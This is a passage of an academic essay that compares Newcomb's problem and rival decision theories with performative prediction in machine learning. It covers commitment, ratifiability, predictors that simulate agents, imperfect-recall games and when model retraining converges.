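
Gauthier concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating by their whole effect on how the agent's life goes. This includes the acts they make possible, such as a sincere promise, as well as the acts they select. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating selects it, so the farmer should return the help even though, when the time comes, leaving for Florida would be better.

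A Stackelberg leader must keep every commitment, but Gauthier thinks agents should keep a promise only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had made none. Someone who offers $100 for an object worth that much to them should pay, even if they find out that the seller would have taken $50. Someone who promised to meet a friend, forgetting they had an important interview, may stay at home and prepare for it.

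Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990) concerns one agent at different times. A resolute agent follows its earlier plan even when it would choose something else if it considered the remaining options afresh. As *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains, McClennen wants the plan to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent acts on it, because coordinating over time saves resources that the agent values at both times. The farmer's promise passes this test, since the farmer is better off exchanging help than harvesting alone. But according to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, the later self has a reason to keep the resolution only when resoluteness gives the best outcome for the earlier and later selves together. A binding commitment could hold the later self to a plan that fails this condition.

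Meacham gives a more formal theory, called cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy s assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a problem includes the agent's beliefs at that point. Its value is

V(s) = the sum, over all possible worlds w, of P₀(w; s) × U₀(w),

where P₀ gives the probabilities of worlds under strategy s, using the agent's initial beliefs, and U₀ gives the worth of each world. The agent should perform the act that the best strategy assigns to its present problem. This is the act it would have bound itself to if it had been able to.

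One of Meacham's examples shows how this works without a predictor. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on without end, all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Accepting any given piece adds to her total whatever she does about the others, so an Eve who judges each act separately accepts them all and ends at 1 − 10 = −9. A strategy of stopping after ten pieces gives her 0.999. No stopping point is best, because one more piece always adds a little. Meacham therefore lets her settle for a strategy that is close enough.

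Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, resembles Meacham's theory. Before observing anything, the agent picks the best rule for mapping observations to acts, then follows that rule. It therefore takes one box even when both boxes are transparent. Meacham's agent chooses among strategies for a person, whereas Dai's theory treats the agent as a computation whose output may matter wherever something runs or predicts it.

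Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Likewise, if the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, its forecast and the agent's act both depend on the same function. With a predictor that is 99 per cent accurate, the agent therefore compares only two possibilities: taking one box with the million probably there, and taking both boxes with it probably absent.

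Functional decision theory doesn't treat every correlation this way. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion contains no model of the agent and doesn't depend on the agent's decision rule. This is like a prediction problem in which the data are the same whichever model one deploys.

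Yudkowsky and Soares test the difference by offering contracts to a causal agent. Before the predictor makes its forecast, the agent would sign a contract to take only one box, because signing would cause a more favorable forecast. It would turn down a contract not to smoke, because signing would not affect the lesion. An agent following functional decision theory would also take one box and smoke, without needing a contract.

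### A predictor without preferences

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has no stated payoff to maximise, so one might object that it isn't giving a best response and there is no Stackelberg game.

The distribution map covers reactions whether or not anyone is maximising a payoff. Weber gives the predictor a payoff of −1 for a forecast inconsistent with the agent's choice and 0 otherwise, but notes that a device programmed to make the same replies would produce the same outcome. The payoff only explains why a predictor would choose those replies.

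The two aren't always interchangeable, though. Suppose a predictor tries to be right as often as possible and gets a signal of each agent's rule that is accurate 99 times in 100. If only one agent in 200 is a one-boxer, about two-thirds of the signals indicating a one-boxer are wrong. The predictor is right most often if it ignores the signal and predicts that everyone will take both boxes, so one-boxers get nothing. A machine that always follows the signal would pay them $990,000 on average. Bagwell's follower ignored a reliable signal for a similar reason. Premise 1 therefore needs a predictor that responds to the agent's rule, and trying to be right doesn't guarantee that it will.

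The premise of Newcomb's problem is easier to satisfy if the predictor can run the agent's program. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) prove in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that a player who is paid to simulate its opponent always does so, which makes the opponent a Stackelberg leader who commits to a single action.

### Holding the forecast fixed

Premise 2 relies on a particular reading of counterfactuals. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) hold that a rational person asks, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. On their reading, the forecast would have been the same whichever act the agent performed. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out the awkward consequence that even a predictor that never errs would have been wrong if the agent had chosen the other act.

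Ordinary speech often allows the past to vary in such sentences. If someone insists on eight hours' sleep and got up at 8 this morning, we can say that if they had got up at 6, they would have gone to bed at 10. *Two-boxing is irrational* accepts, however, that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate a reading that holds the past fixed. Premise 2 is then true of causal decision theory by definition, but we still need to ask why an agent should use that reading when it chooses.

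*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) says that both readings can be rational. A two-boxer assumes that the forecast would have been the same if the choice had been different, while a one-boxer assumes that it would have matched the different choice. Neither has to believe that the choice causes the forecast. The paper compares the two-boxer's reasoning with Cournot's market and describes the one-boxer as being in "Stackelberg competition with the past".

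They extend the one-boxer's reasoning to games in which everyone is predictable and knows it. In one of their examples, Peter can walk away, leaving both players with 0, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. In an ordinary analysis, Mary would cheat if trusted, so Peter walks away. On the one-boxer's reasoning, if Mary were going to cheat, Peter would have foreseen it and she would never have had the chance. She therefore cooperates, and Peter trusts her. Like Gauthier's farmer, she moves second but gains because the first player responds to how she will choose.

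Fourny and colleagues agree with the parallel but deny that rationality alone determines which side is right. They don't say which assumption is correct for a given predictor. For Yudkowsky and Soares, that depends on whether the forecast comes from something that models the agent's decision.

A more radical objection is that no single problem contains both lines of reasoning. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, write g for the forecast and y for the agent's choice. The one-boxer factors their joint probability as

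P(y, g) = P(g | y) P(y),

where the predictor sets the first term and the agent sets the second. The two-boxer factors it as

P(y, g) = P(y | g) P(g),

where the predictor sets P(g) and the agent sets P(y | g), making its choice independent of the forecast.

The two sets of assumptions conflict. If the choice is independent of the forecast, the predictor forecasts one box equally often for one-boxers and two-boxers. But a predictor with accuracy α forecasts one box for a share α of the one-boxers and 1 − α of the two-boxers. These shares are equal only if α is one half, so independence requires a predictor no better than a coin toss. This argument does not apply to an agent that is certain to take one option, because it never makes the other choice. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the paradox disappears once one specifies which game the agent is playing.

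Another version of *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) adds that the predictor's accuracy and the players' goals are irrelevant. This is true of the conflict between the two factorisations, which arises at any accuracy other than one half. But both still affect what the agent should do in the one-boxer's game, where taking one box has the higher expected payoff only if the predictor is more than 50.05 per cent accurate.

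This analysis supports much of the parallel. Wolpert and Benford note that ordinary game theory could represent the one-boxer's reasoning only as a two-stage game in which the agent chooses and the predictor then replies. This is the commitment game, and the two-boxer's reasoning fits simultaneous play. Wolpert and Benford reject the two-stage game as a description of Newcomb's problem because the predictor acts first.

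We have to choose between the two games only if the forecast and the act are the only variables. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* adds a third, the agent's disposition, a psychological state that causes the choice and that the predictor reads in advance. The disposition explains why the forecast and the act match, although neither causes the other. To evaluate an act, we consider what would happen if the act changed and the disposition stayed the same, while to evaluate a policy, we consider what would happen if the disposition changed. We can do both for the same problem without contradiction. Wolpert and Benford are still right that the predictor can remain accurate only if agents rarely act against their dispositions.

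Weber makes the answer depend on the agent's belief about the order of moves. The predictor fills the opaque box, the agent chooses, and then, with probability p, the predictor sees the agent's choice and can change the contents. Let x be the amount placed in the box at the start. The agent expects

(1 − p)x + p × $1,000,000 from one box, and

(1 − p)x + $1,000 from both.

Taking one box is at least as good as taking both when p is 0.001 or more. The predictor knows p and can work this out, so its forecast is always right. The agent gets $1,000,000 if p is above 0.001 and $1,000 if it is below.

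This threshold is the earlier one in another form. A predictor that sees the choice with probability 0.001 and otherwise guesses by tossing a fair coin is right with probability 0.001 + 0.999/2, which is 50.05 per cent. But in Weber's game, unlike in the earlier calculation, the agent takes one box because it may really be moving first, so a causal decision theorist can agree. An agent that is certain the boxes' contents are already fixed has p = 0 and should take both, however accurate the predictor is. Nozick's original problem includes that certainty, so Weber explains why a doubtful agent might take one box but does not settle the dispute over Nozick's agent.

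### Wishing to have committed

Even if we grant the premises and conclude that the best policy is to take one box, Gibbard and Harper would deny that this gives the agent a reason to leave the $1,000 behind. In their view, one-boxers get rich because the predictor rewards irrationality, and this doesn't make their choice rational. Lewis adds that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't there when they chose. They may wish they had been the kind of agent for whom the predictor fills the box, but by the time they choose, they can only affect whether they get the $1,000.

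Gauthier's opponent, who he suggests might be Derek Parfit, takes the same view of the farmer. It may be rational to make oneself irrational in order to promise sincerely, but keeping the promise is still irrational. Gauthier finds no contradiction in this view. He objects that it makes rational deliberation defeat its own purpose when another account of rationality would avoid this. Whether that counts against the view depends on whether rationality is supposed to select good ways of deliberating or only good acts.

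Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will choose, not to how the agent reasons, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. They contrast this with a predictor that rewards people for following the rule of picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Such a predictor would reward the decision procedure itself, so success with it would be little evidence that the procedure was good.

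The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a reversed case, Newcomb's Revenge, in which the predictor favours agents with a two-boxing disposition. He regards it as completely analogous to the original. If the analogy is right, one-boxers can't infer from their wealth in Newcomb's problem that their disposition is better in general. The value of a disposition depends on which predictors the agent is likely to meet, much as a model's performative risk depends on the distribution map.

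Lewis asks whether one-boxers must at least admit that a predictor could reward irrationality. If a predictor announced a million for whichever choice is irrational under evidential decision theory, the announcement would make that choice good news, and therefore rational by the theory's own standard. The scenario contradicts itself, so an evidential one-boxer can consistently reject Gibbard and Harper's explanation. Lewis calls the result a standoff.

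Defenders of the standard theories also blame the agent's loss on its inability to bind itself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that cases like Eve's show only how useful it is to be able to bind oneself. Meacham objects that adding this ability changes the problem. Eve has to decide what to do without it, and telling her that she would do well in another situation doesn't help. Some theories let her do well even without the ability, so her loss counts against the theories that don't.

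The reply also doesn't solve Newcomb's problem for causal decision theory. Meacham imagines a predictor who made the forecast before the agent was born. Even an agent able to bind itself from its first moment can't cause a different forecast, so a causal agent binds itself to taking both boxes, while an evidential agent binds itself to taking only one. The causal and evidential versions of cohesive decision theory disagree in the same way, since each recommends what its agent would have bound itself to do.

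This case also limits premise 3. Ranking whole policies doesn't by itself make the forecast vary with them. A policy-level theory must also specify what depends on a policy, and if it includes only the policy's causal effects, it can still recommend taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this result because, in their theory, a forecast can depend on the agent's decision function even if the predictor ran its model before the agent existed.

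One can also treat the two verdicts as simple time inconsistency, as in monetary policy. Before the forecast, an agent that can bind itself should commit to one box. After the forecast, it should take both. Standard expected-utility theory gives both answers, so we wouldn't need a new theory to explain the conflict. On this view, theories that have the agent choose a program or a function only appear to do better at the moment of choice, because they assume that the agent can't rewrite the program later.

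This objection accepts that judging policies corresponds to commitment and judging acts to best response. It denies only that an uncommitted agent should act as if it were committed. It is strongest for an agent that could have bound itself but didn't. An agent whose behavior was forecast before it existed never had that chance. Someone who writes a decision-making program before the forecast does have it, and under standard theory they should write one that takes one box. The program must still choose one box when it runs, which it won't do if it always picks the act with the best consequences at the time.

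The proponent of time inconsistency can reply that the programmer's decision doesn't determine what a person already facing the boxes should do. That person can't acquire a one-boxing rule by wishing for one. Resolving earlier to take one box isn't enough either. If an agent would reconsider in front of the boxes and take both, its rule was always to take both, and an accurate predictor will have left the opaque box empty.

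## Where the comparison with decision theory holds and where it fails

Newcomb's predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses, but most people who react to a deployed model do so after its release. This difference in timing changes what causal decision theory recommends, and therefore how closely the two disputes match.

### Reactions that come after the choice

When a bank deploys a new scoring rule, the rule causes its customers to change their behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues therefore suggest reading D(θ) as an interventional distribution, meaning the distribution of the data that would appear if someone set the parameters to θ and interfered with nothing else. On this reading, PR(θ) is the expected loss that deploying θ would cause. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would cause, so a causal decision theorist deploys the performative optimum.

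This argument applies to a single act of deployment, without reference to policies. In the coin example, deploying 0.4 leads to a risk of 0.170 and deploying 0.267 leads to 0.179, so an agent who judges that act alone chooses 0.4. A forecaster who retrains until reaching 0.267 and then stops has compared the candidates on tosses that the old model produced, although each candidate would have produced different ones. A causal theorist would say that this forecaster has ignored an effect of the act. Ignoring it is harmless only if the loss depends only on existing data, as in a contest that scores every entry on last year's records.

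The word "interventional" also rules out the opposite mistake, which is to treat a correlation between models and outcomes as an effect of the model. Suppose banks in poor regions tend to use strict models, and their customers default more often for reasons unrelated to the model. Industry records will then show more defaults under strict models, even if strictness has no effect. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) formally separates the quantities that evidential and causal decision theory maximize. Evidential theory picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who choose a. Causal theory picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), the average utility if an intervention made everyone do a. Performative risk is a causal quantity like E(U(a)), with loss in place of utility.

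### Reactions to a forecast of the choice

In a variant of the coin example, the reaction comes first. The evening before, someone who knows the forecaster well predicts which θ the forecaster will use and sets the coin's tilt to 0.2 plus a quarter of the predicted θ. If these predictions are accurate, the records look the same as in the original example, and forecasters who use θ = 0.4 still see heads 80 per cent of the time at X = 1. To tell the two set-ups apart, one would have to switch θ at random at the last minute and see whether the share of heads changes.

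In the new set-up, a causal theorist holds the tilt fixed. A forecaster who expects to use 0.4 should believe that the tilt is 0.3, and would then prefer to use 0.3. As with retraining, the switching stops only at 0.267. So 0.267 is the only ratifiable choice, meaning the only one that still looks best when the forecaster assumes they will choose it. In general, the ratifiable choices here are the performatively stable models.

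Oesterheld and colleagues make the same point about the oracle game, in which a second player announces the probabilities that follow from the expert's forecast. If a causal agent believes that its report does not cause those probabilities, its ratifiable reports are the Nash equilibria of the game. They connect this to the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who asked in 2013 what one should believe when the truth depends on what one believes. They say that the deliberational causal theory she discusses would lead to the Nash equilibria, whereas an evidential theory would lead to the performative optimum.

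There may be several ratifiable choices or none. The bank run has three. The jumping outcome has none among single forecasts. A game in Casper (2020), *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, also has none. A predictor puts a debt of $1 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent to pick and $3 in the other, and the agent may decline to play. The boxes always total $2, so whatever a causal agent believes about the prediction, it expects at least $1 from one of them. It therefore plays and loses $1 every round, whereas an agent that took the predictor's reaction into account would decline.

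The table sets out what causal decision theory recommends in four kinds of case.

| | The reaction follows the choice | The reaction precedes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing a model** | Customers respond to a bank's new score: the performative optimum | Spammers adapt to a forecast of next month's filter: a stable model, if one exists |
| **Choosing one output** | Depositors respond to a published chance of a bank run: the performative optimum | Newcomb's problem: the best response, which is to take both boxes |

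When the reaction follows the choice of model, judging acts and judging policies both lead to the optimal model rather than one that is merely stable. Stackelberg commitment corresponds to judging policies, and Nash best response to judging acts, only when the reaction comes before the choice.

A single system can fall under both headings. Suppose the coin's tilt is set on the day the forecaster releases a model, and the forecaster can still overrule the model before each toss. On release day, a causal theorist deploys 0.4. On a toss with X = 1, the chance of heads is 0.8 whatever the forecaster announces, so the same theorist overrules the model's 0.9 and announces 0.8, which lowers the expected loss from 0.170 to 0.160. If the coin instead responded to the announcements the forecaster would actually make, the forecaster would be like the government that promises zero inflation, and releasing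 0.4 would achieve nothing.

### Evidential theory and policies

Evidential decision theory differs from policy-level evaluation, although both take one box in Newcomb's problem. When the boxes are transparent, an evidential agent who sees the million takes both. Casper regards this as a weakness that evidential and causal agents share. Both revise their plans after each observation, so neither can make a choice that looks worse at the time but belongs to the best policy.

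Casper also describes a case called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $1. On heads it pays the agent $10, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. A rule of paying on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50. But an agent that hears the request already knows that the coin landed tails. Paying then neither causes a better outcome nor provides evidence of one, so an agent following either theory refuses.

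Even with an opaque box, the evidential agent takes one box only because it hasn't looked inside. If it looked first, it would take both boxes whatever it found, and a predictor that is right 99 times in 100 would usually have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. The agent expects $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't, so it should pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. An agent that follows the best policy would leave the $1,000 behind in either case, so it has no reason to avoid looking.

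Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses a related case against evidential theory. Suppose the predictor relies on a gene, and you could pay $500 to find out which variant you have. You would take both boxes after either result, so you might as well take both now and save the fee. Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's reply that your choice is evidence about the box before the test but not afterwards, so these are different problems and may have different answers. The reply is consistent, but it confirms that someone who follows evidential theory doesn't evaluate a rule once and then keep to it.

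The smoking lesion separates evidential from policy-level evaluation in a different way, because the correlation doesn't depend on a prediction. In a made-up example, half the population has the lesion, and 80 per cent of those people smoke, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Half of the people with the lesion get cancer, and nobody else does. Smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer has a utility of −10.

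| | Average among those who make this choice | Average if everyone made it |
|---|---|---|
| **Smoke** | −3 | −1.5 |
| **Don't smoke** | −1 | −2.5 |

Smoking is the wrong choice under evidential theory, which uses the column for those who make the choice, but the right one under causal theory, which uses the column for everyone. Policy-level evaluation also favors smoking, because the rule people follow doesn't affect whether they have the lesion. Sjölander treats the problem as ordinary statistical confounding and similarly proposes to measure a decision theory's performance by imagining an intervention that makes a whole population follow it.

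Some defenders of evidential theory answer that an agent can notice its own urge to smoke. The urge is already evidence of the lesion, so smoking adds no further evidence. Casper objects that this answer fails if the correlation is perfect, for instance if an infallible predictor announces that the agent either has the lesion and will smoke, or has no lesion and won't. Neal considers a lesion that affects people's decision rules but not their desires, so that there is no urge to notice. In that case, having the rule "smoke" is evidence of the lesion, and an agent that conditioned on its rule instead of its act would still refuse to smoke.

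So we have to settle separately whether to rank acts or rules and which kind of dependence to count. Meacham's case, in which the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, raised the second question. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, add that a causal agent's answer depends on when we imagine it choosing. If the predictor reads the agent's genes, and we imagine the agent choosing before birth with control over those genes, the agent would commit to taking one box instead of both.

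### Predictors that run a copy of the agent

A predictor might forecast an agent's choice by running a copy of the agent and watching what the copy does. The copy chooses before the predictor fills the box, so its choice causes the predictor's reaction. If the copy's experience is just like the original's, an agent facing the boxes can't tell whether it is the copy or the original.

Cooper and colleagues work out what a causal agent should do if it thinks that either is equally likely. If it is the copy, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is the original, taking one box costs $1,000. Taking one box therefore gains

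0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

in expectation. The odds needn't be even. The gain is positive whenever the chance of being the copy is above 1 in 1,001, close to the threshold for Weber's agent, who thought the predictor might still be able to change the boxes. But the argument assumes that the copy cares about the original's money. A copy that wanted only money for itself would have no reason to prefer either choice.

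The argument also fails if the agent can tell whether it is the copy or the original. A causal agent would then take one box if it were the copy and both if it were the original, and the original would leave with $1,001,000. The learner with the extra bit in the prisoner's dilemma experiment did much the same. Kovařík and colleagues therefore assume that a simulated program either doesn't find out that it is in a simulation or can't act on that knowledge.

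They also show what happens if the simulation costs money. In their example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI system. If the system cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses the $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can run the program first to see what it will do. In one equilibrium, the system defects 7 per cent of the time, just often enough to make the test worth its price, and Alice runs the test five times in six. She averages a gain of $16,250 and the company $25,000. In another equilibrium, the system usually defects, and Alice keeps her money without testing. Simulation that costs money therefore doesn't give the simulated player a reason to cooperate every time.

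### Dividing belief among one's selves

A less accurate predictor raises the question of what probability the agent should assign to being the copy. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor tosses a coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails it runs a copy of the agent and decides based on the copy's choice, so it is right 75 per cent of the time. The choice is made once on heads, by the original, and twice on tails, by the copy and the original.

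One rule, generalised thirding, gives each situation a probability proportional to the number of times the agent expects to be in it. Here all three situations are equally likely, so the chance of being the copy is 1/3. Halfing keeps heads and tails at one half each and splits the tails half equally between the copy and the original, so the chance is 1/4.

With a million in the box, both rules lead a causal agent to take one box. They come apart if the opaque box can hold only $2,500. An agent planning in advance would still choose to take one box, which averages $1,875 against $1,625 for taking both. For a causal agent in front of the boxes, the gain from taking one is

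1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 = $167 under thirding, and

1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125 under halfing.

The halfer takes both boxes and so departs from the best plan.

Thirding gives the right answer here because of a general result about games of imperfect recall, in which a player may forget earlier moves or face the same decision twice without knowing it. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that a causal agent with generalised thirding has no reason to deviate from the policy that is best when chosen in advance. The usual example is an absent-minded driver who has to take the second exit to get home and can't tell the two exits apart. If getting home is worth 4, taking the first exit 0, and driving past both 1, a driver who continues at each exit with probability p averages 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest at p = 2/3.

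The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so when the driver is at an exit, generalised thirding puts the chance that it is the first at 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit, if the driver keeps to the plan at the second, and 1 at the second exit, so its expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Neither is better, so the driver can keep to the plan. The plan is an equilibrium among the driver's selves, in which each self takes the behaviour of the others as given. A halfer would put the chance of being at the first exit at 2/3, value leaving at 1.33 and continuing at 1.67, and so abandon the plan.

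To see why this works in general, suppose the agent makes some action slightly more likely wherever it faces the decision. The policy's value changes in proportion to a weighted sum of the gains from taking the action once in each situation, where the weights are the expected numbers of visits. Generalised thirding uses the same weights, so the gain the causal agent calculates has the same sign as the change in the policy's value. No small change of this kind improves the best policy, so no single self gains by deviating from it.

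The argument doesn't work in reverse, because bad policies can pass the same test. Cooper and colleagues give an example with twins in a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only her twin Theodora does, 2 if neither does, and 0 if only Dorothea does. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the other occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. She would do the same if she ran three copies of Dorothea on each occasion and followed the majority five times in six. With six copies and one original, Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being a copy.

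| Chance that Dorothea cooperates | Her average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | 2.19 |

If Dorothea expects to follow any one of these policies, she has no reason to switch to another. They include both the best and the worst of all her policies. Stable models had the same weakness, since the only stable model in one earlier example had the highest performative risk.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that every game of imperfect recall has a causal equilibrium. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) pairs causal decision theory with the rule of generalised thirding, and evidential decision theory with that of generalised double halving. The two pairings have the same equilibria if the player never faces the same decision twice in one run of the game.

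An agent that combines evidential decision theory with thirding can choose the option that is worth less in advance, as *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows. Suppose an agent faces a choice once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Left yields 5 on heads only, and Right yields 2 each time on tails only. In advance, Left is worth 2.5 and Right 2. An evidential thirder gives heads a probability of 1/3, so it values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 1.67 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 2.67, and chooses Right. It counts the second occasion twice, once in the probability of tails and again in treating its choice as evidence of what it does on the other occasion.

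### Predictors that sort people into categories

Neal argues that causal theory is right in every case, but that its advice depends on how the predictor works. A predictor that someone could build today would sort people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and predict that each person will choose what most people in their category chose in the past. It wouldn't have to be very accurate, since evidential theory recommends taking one box at an accuracy of 50.05 per cent. Neal thinks people facing such a predictor should take both boxes.

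Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time. Under evidential decision theory, taking one box has an expected value of $800,000 and taking both has an expected value of $201,000. Your choice and the forecast might be linked through religion, family, the books people have read or many other things, and you don't know which. Neal argues that if you knew the link, you would see that your choice can't affect what is in the box, and you would take both. If that is right for every possible link, it is also right when you don't know the link. Neal thinks one-boxers may feel otherwise because nobody can picture so many possible causes at once.

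The argument for matching policies with commitment assumed that the predictor responds to the agent's own rule, but a predictor that sorts people into categories responds to what other people did. If one philosophy student resolves to take one box, the forecast for philosophy students stays the same, and the student loses $1,000. Evaluating that student's policy rather than the single act therefore also favours taking both boxes, unless the other students' decisions depend on the same reasoning. If all philosophy students adopted one-boxing, however, the predictor's records would change and later students would find the million. Like the forecasters who shared a coin, the students have little influence individually but a lot together. Neal groups the prisoner's dilemma and voting in large elections with this case, and concludes that someone who cares only about the stated payoffs should defect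 in the dilemma and stay at home on election day.

Neal thinks a predictor could be right 9,999 times in 10,000 only by simulating the person's thoughts in detail, because a person's choice may depend on whether they happen to remember something or a pencil breaks during a calculation. He assumes functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works, not on what it is made of. The simulated person would then be conscious and unable to tell that they aren't the original, so both causal and evidential decision theory recommend taking one box. If the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several, it may be best to choose at random.

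### Doubts about being a copy

One objection is that the simulation changes the problem. Newcomb's agent is supposed to know that the boxes' contents are already fixed, and an agent who may be a simulated copy doesn't know this. Neal accepts that one can read the problem this strictly, but thinks that on this reading a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible.

Another objection is that a simulation might have no experiences. Anyone who has experiences would then know that they weren't the simulation, so Neal would treat the predictor like one that uses categories and again advise taking both boxes. The recommendation to take one box therefore depends on the disputed view that a simulation would be conscious. Neal also notes that a perfect simulation is impossible, because quantum mechanics rules out copying a physical state exactly without disturbing it. People who knew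 that such simulations existed would also have to wonder whether the original person and the money were real.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the predictor may not need to run a literal copy. Perhaps an agent should give some probability to being anything that is certain to act as it does. But the agent would then have to ignore obvious differences between itself and the other candidates. Suppose two twins in a prisoner's dilemma reason alike but wear shoes of different colours. A twin who looks down knows which one they are, and if they reason causally, they then have no reason to cooperate, even though the twins' choices still match. To have a reason to cooperate, each twin would have to give some probability to being the other twin, even after seeing their own shoes.

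Simulations also can't reproduce every way in which a predictor might depend on an agent. Suppose an agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with probability 4p(1 − p). The box is certain to be empty when p is 0 and certain to be full when p is one half. If the predictor works by running copies of the agent, every copy takes both boxes when p is 0, so the predictor must leave the box empty whenever it sees that result. But the same result can occur by chance when p is one half, so the box can't be certain to be full. For smooth cases like this one, Cooper and colleagues replace the count of copies with the local slope of the dependence, and the best policy again passes the causal agent's test.

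When the dependence jumps, no such repair works in general. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem in which a causal agent would always want to deviate from the best policy, provided that its beliefs meet two modest conditions. The agent must give some probability to being any exact copy of itself that may exist, and none to being in situations that never arise. The paper's positive results also don't cover Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem if the agent can randomise, because the chance of a full box then jumps from 0 to 1 when the agent becomes certain to take one box. This jump occurs because Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to randomise.

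## Which supervised training procedures reach which solution

A bank that refits its model every month learns from data that its current model has produced. So does a forecaster who nudges a model after each batch of outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues analyse both habits as algorithms. Retraining replaces the deployed model θₜ with the model that does best on its data:

θₜ₊₁ = the b that minimises J(θₜ, b).

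Repeated gradient descent only takes a step in the direction that lowers the loss on those data:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η·J₂(θₜ, θₜ).

Here η is the step size, and J₂ is again the rate at which the loss changes with the judged model. For the coin, starting from θ = 0.2, retraining gives 0.25, then 0.2625, then 0.2656, while gradient descent with η = 0.25 gives 0.225, then 0.241. Both approach the stable model, 0.267.

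Neither the retraining rule nor the gradient descent rule contains J₁, the reaction term. Standard training software differentiates the average loss over stored cases and treats the cases as constants. A single batch also doesn't show how its cases would have differed under another model. Retraining therefore stops only at a model that is already the best fit to its own data, which is the definition of a stable model. Gradient descent stops inside the allowed range only where J₂ is zero, which is the same condition for a convex loss. Neither procedure can therefore detect that the coin's performative risk is still falling at 0.267.

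### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε < γ/β. As before, ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β bounds how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data and, in their proof, also with the model.

Moving the deployed model by d moves its best refit by at most εβd/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, refitting therefore brings any two different models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one model stays the same when refitted, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point.

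The ratio εβ/γ also bounds how slowly the refits converge. In the coin example, each refit cuts the remaining distance to a quarter. At a ratio of 0.99, a tenfold reduction in that distance is guaranteed only after about 230 refits.

Retraining can fail if any part of the condition is missing. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, θ lies between −1 and 1, deploying θ produces the outcome εθ, and the loss is the outcome times θ. This loss is linear in θ, so γ is zero. Deploying a positive θ makes the outcomes positive, so the best refit is −1, which makes the outcomes negative, so the next best refit is 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the reaction is. Small gradient steps would instead shrink θ towards zero, which is the stable model and, in this example, also the optimum.

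Perdomo and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges under a stricter condition than the one they used for retraining, and they left open whether gradient descent needs that stricter condition. Later work, summarised in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, found that gradient descent with shrinking steps converges under the same condition as retraining.

The guarantee for retraining assumes that the deployer sees the whole distribution after each deployment. Kabra and Patel (2024) show in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* that a model retrained on the same number of fresh cases each round keeps fluctuating around the stable solution. Suppose the model's parameter θ estimates the mean of data with variance 1, and that mean moves by half a unit for each unit of θ. With 100 cases per round, the typical distance between θ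 and the stable solution levels off at about 0.115. This error shrinks to zero if the number of cases grows over time, even slowly, or if the deployer adds a penalty for moving away from the previous model and raises that penalty each round.

### The credit-scoring simulation

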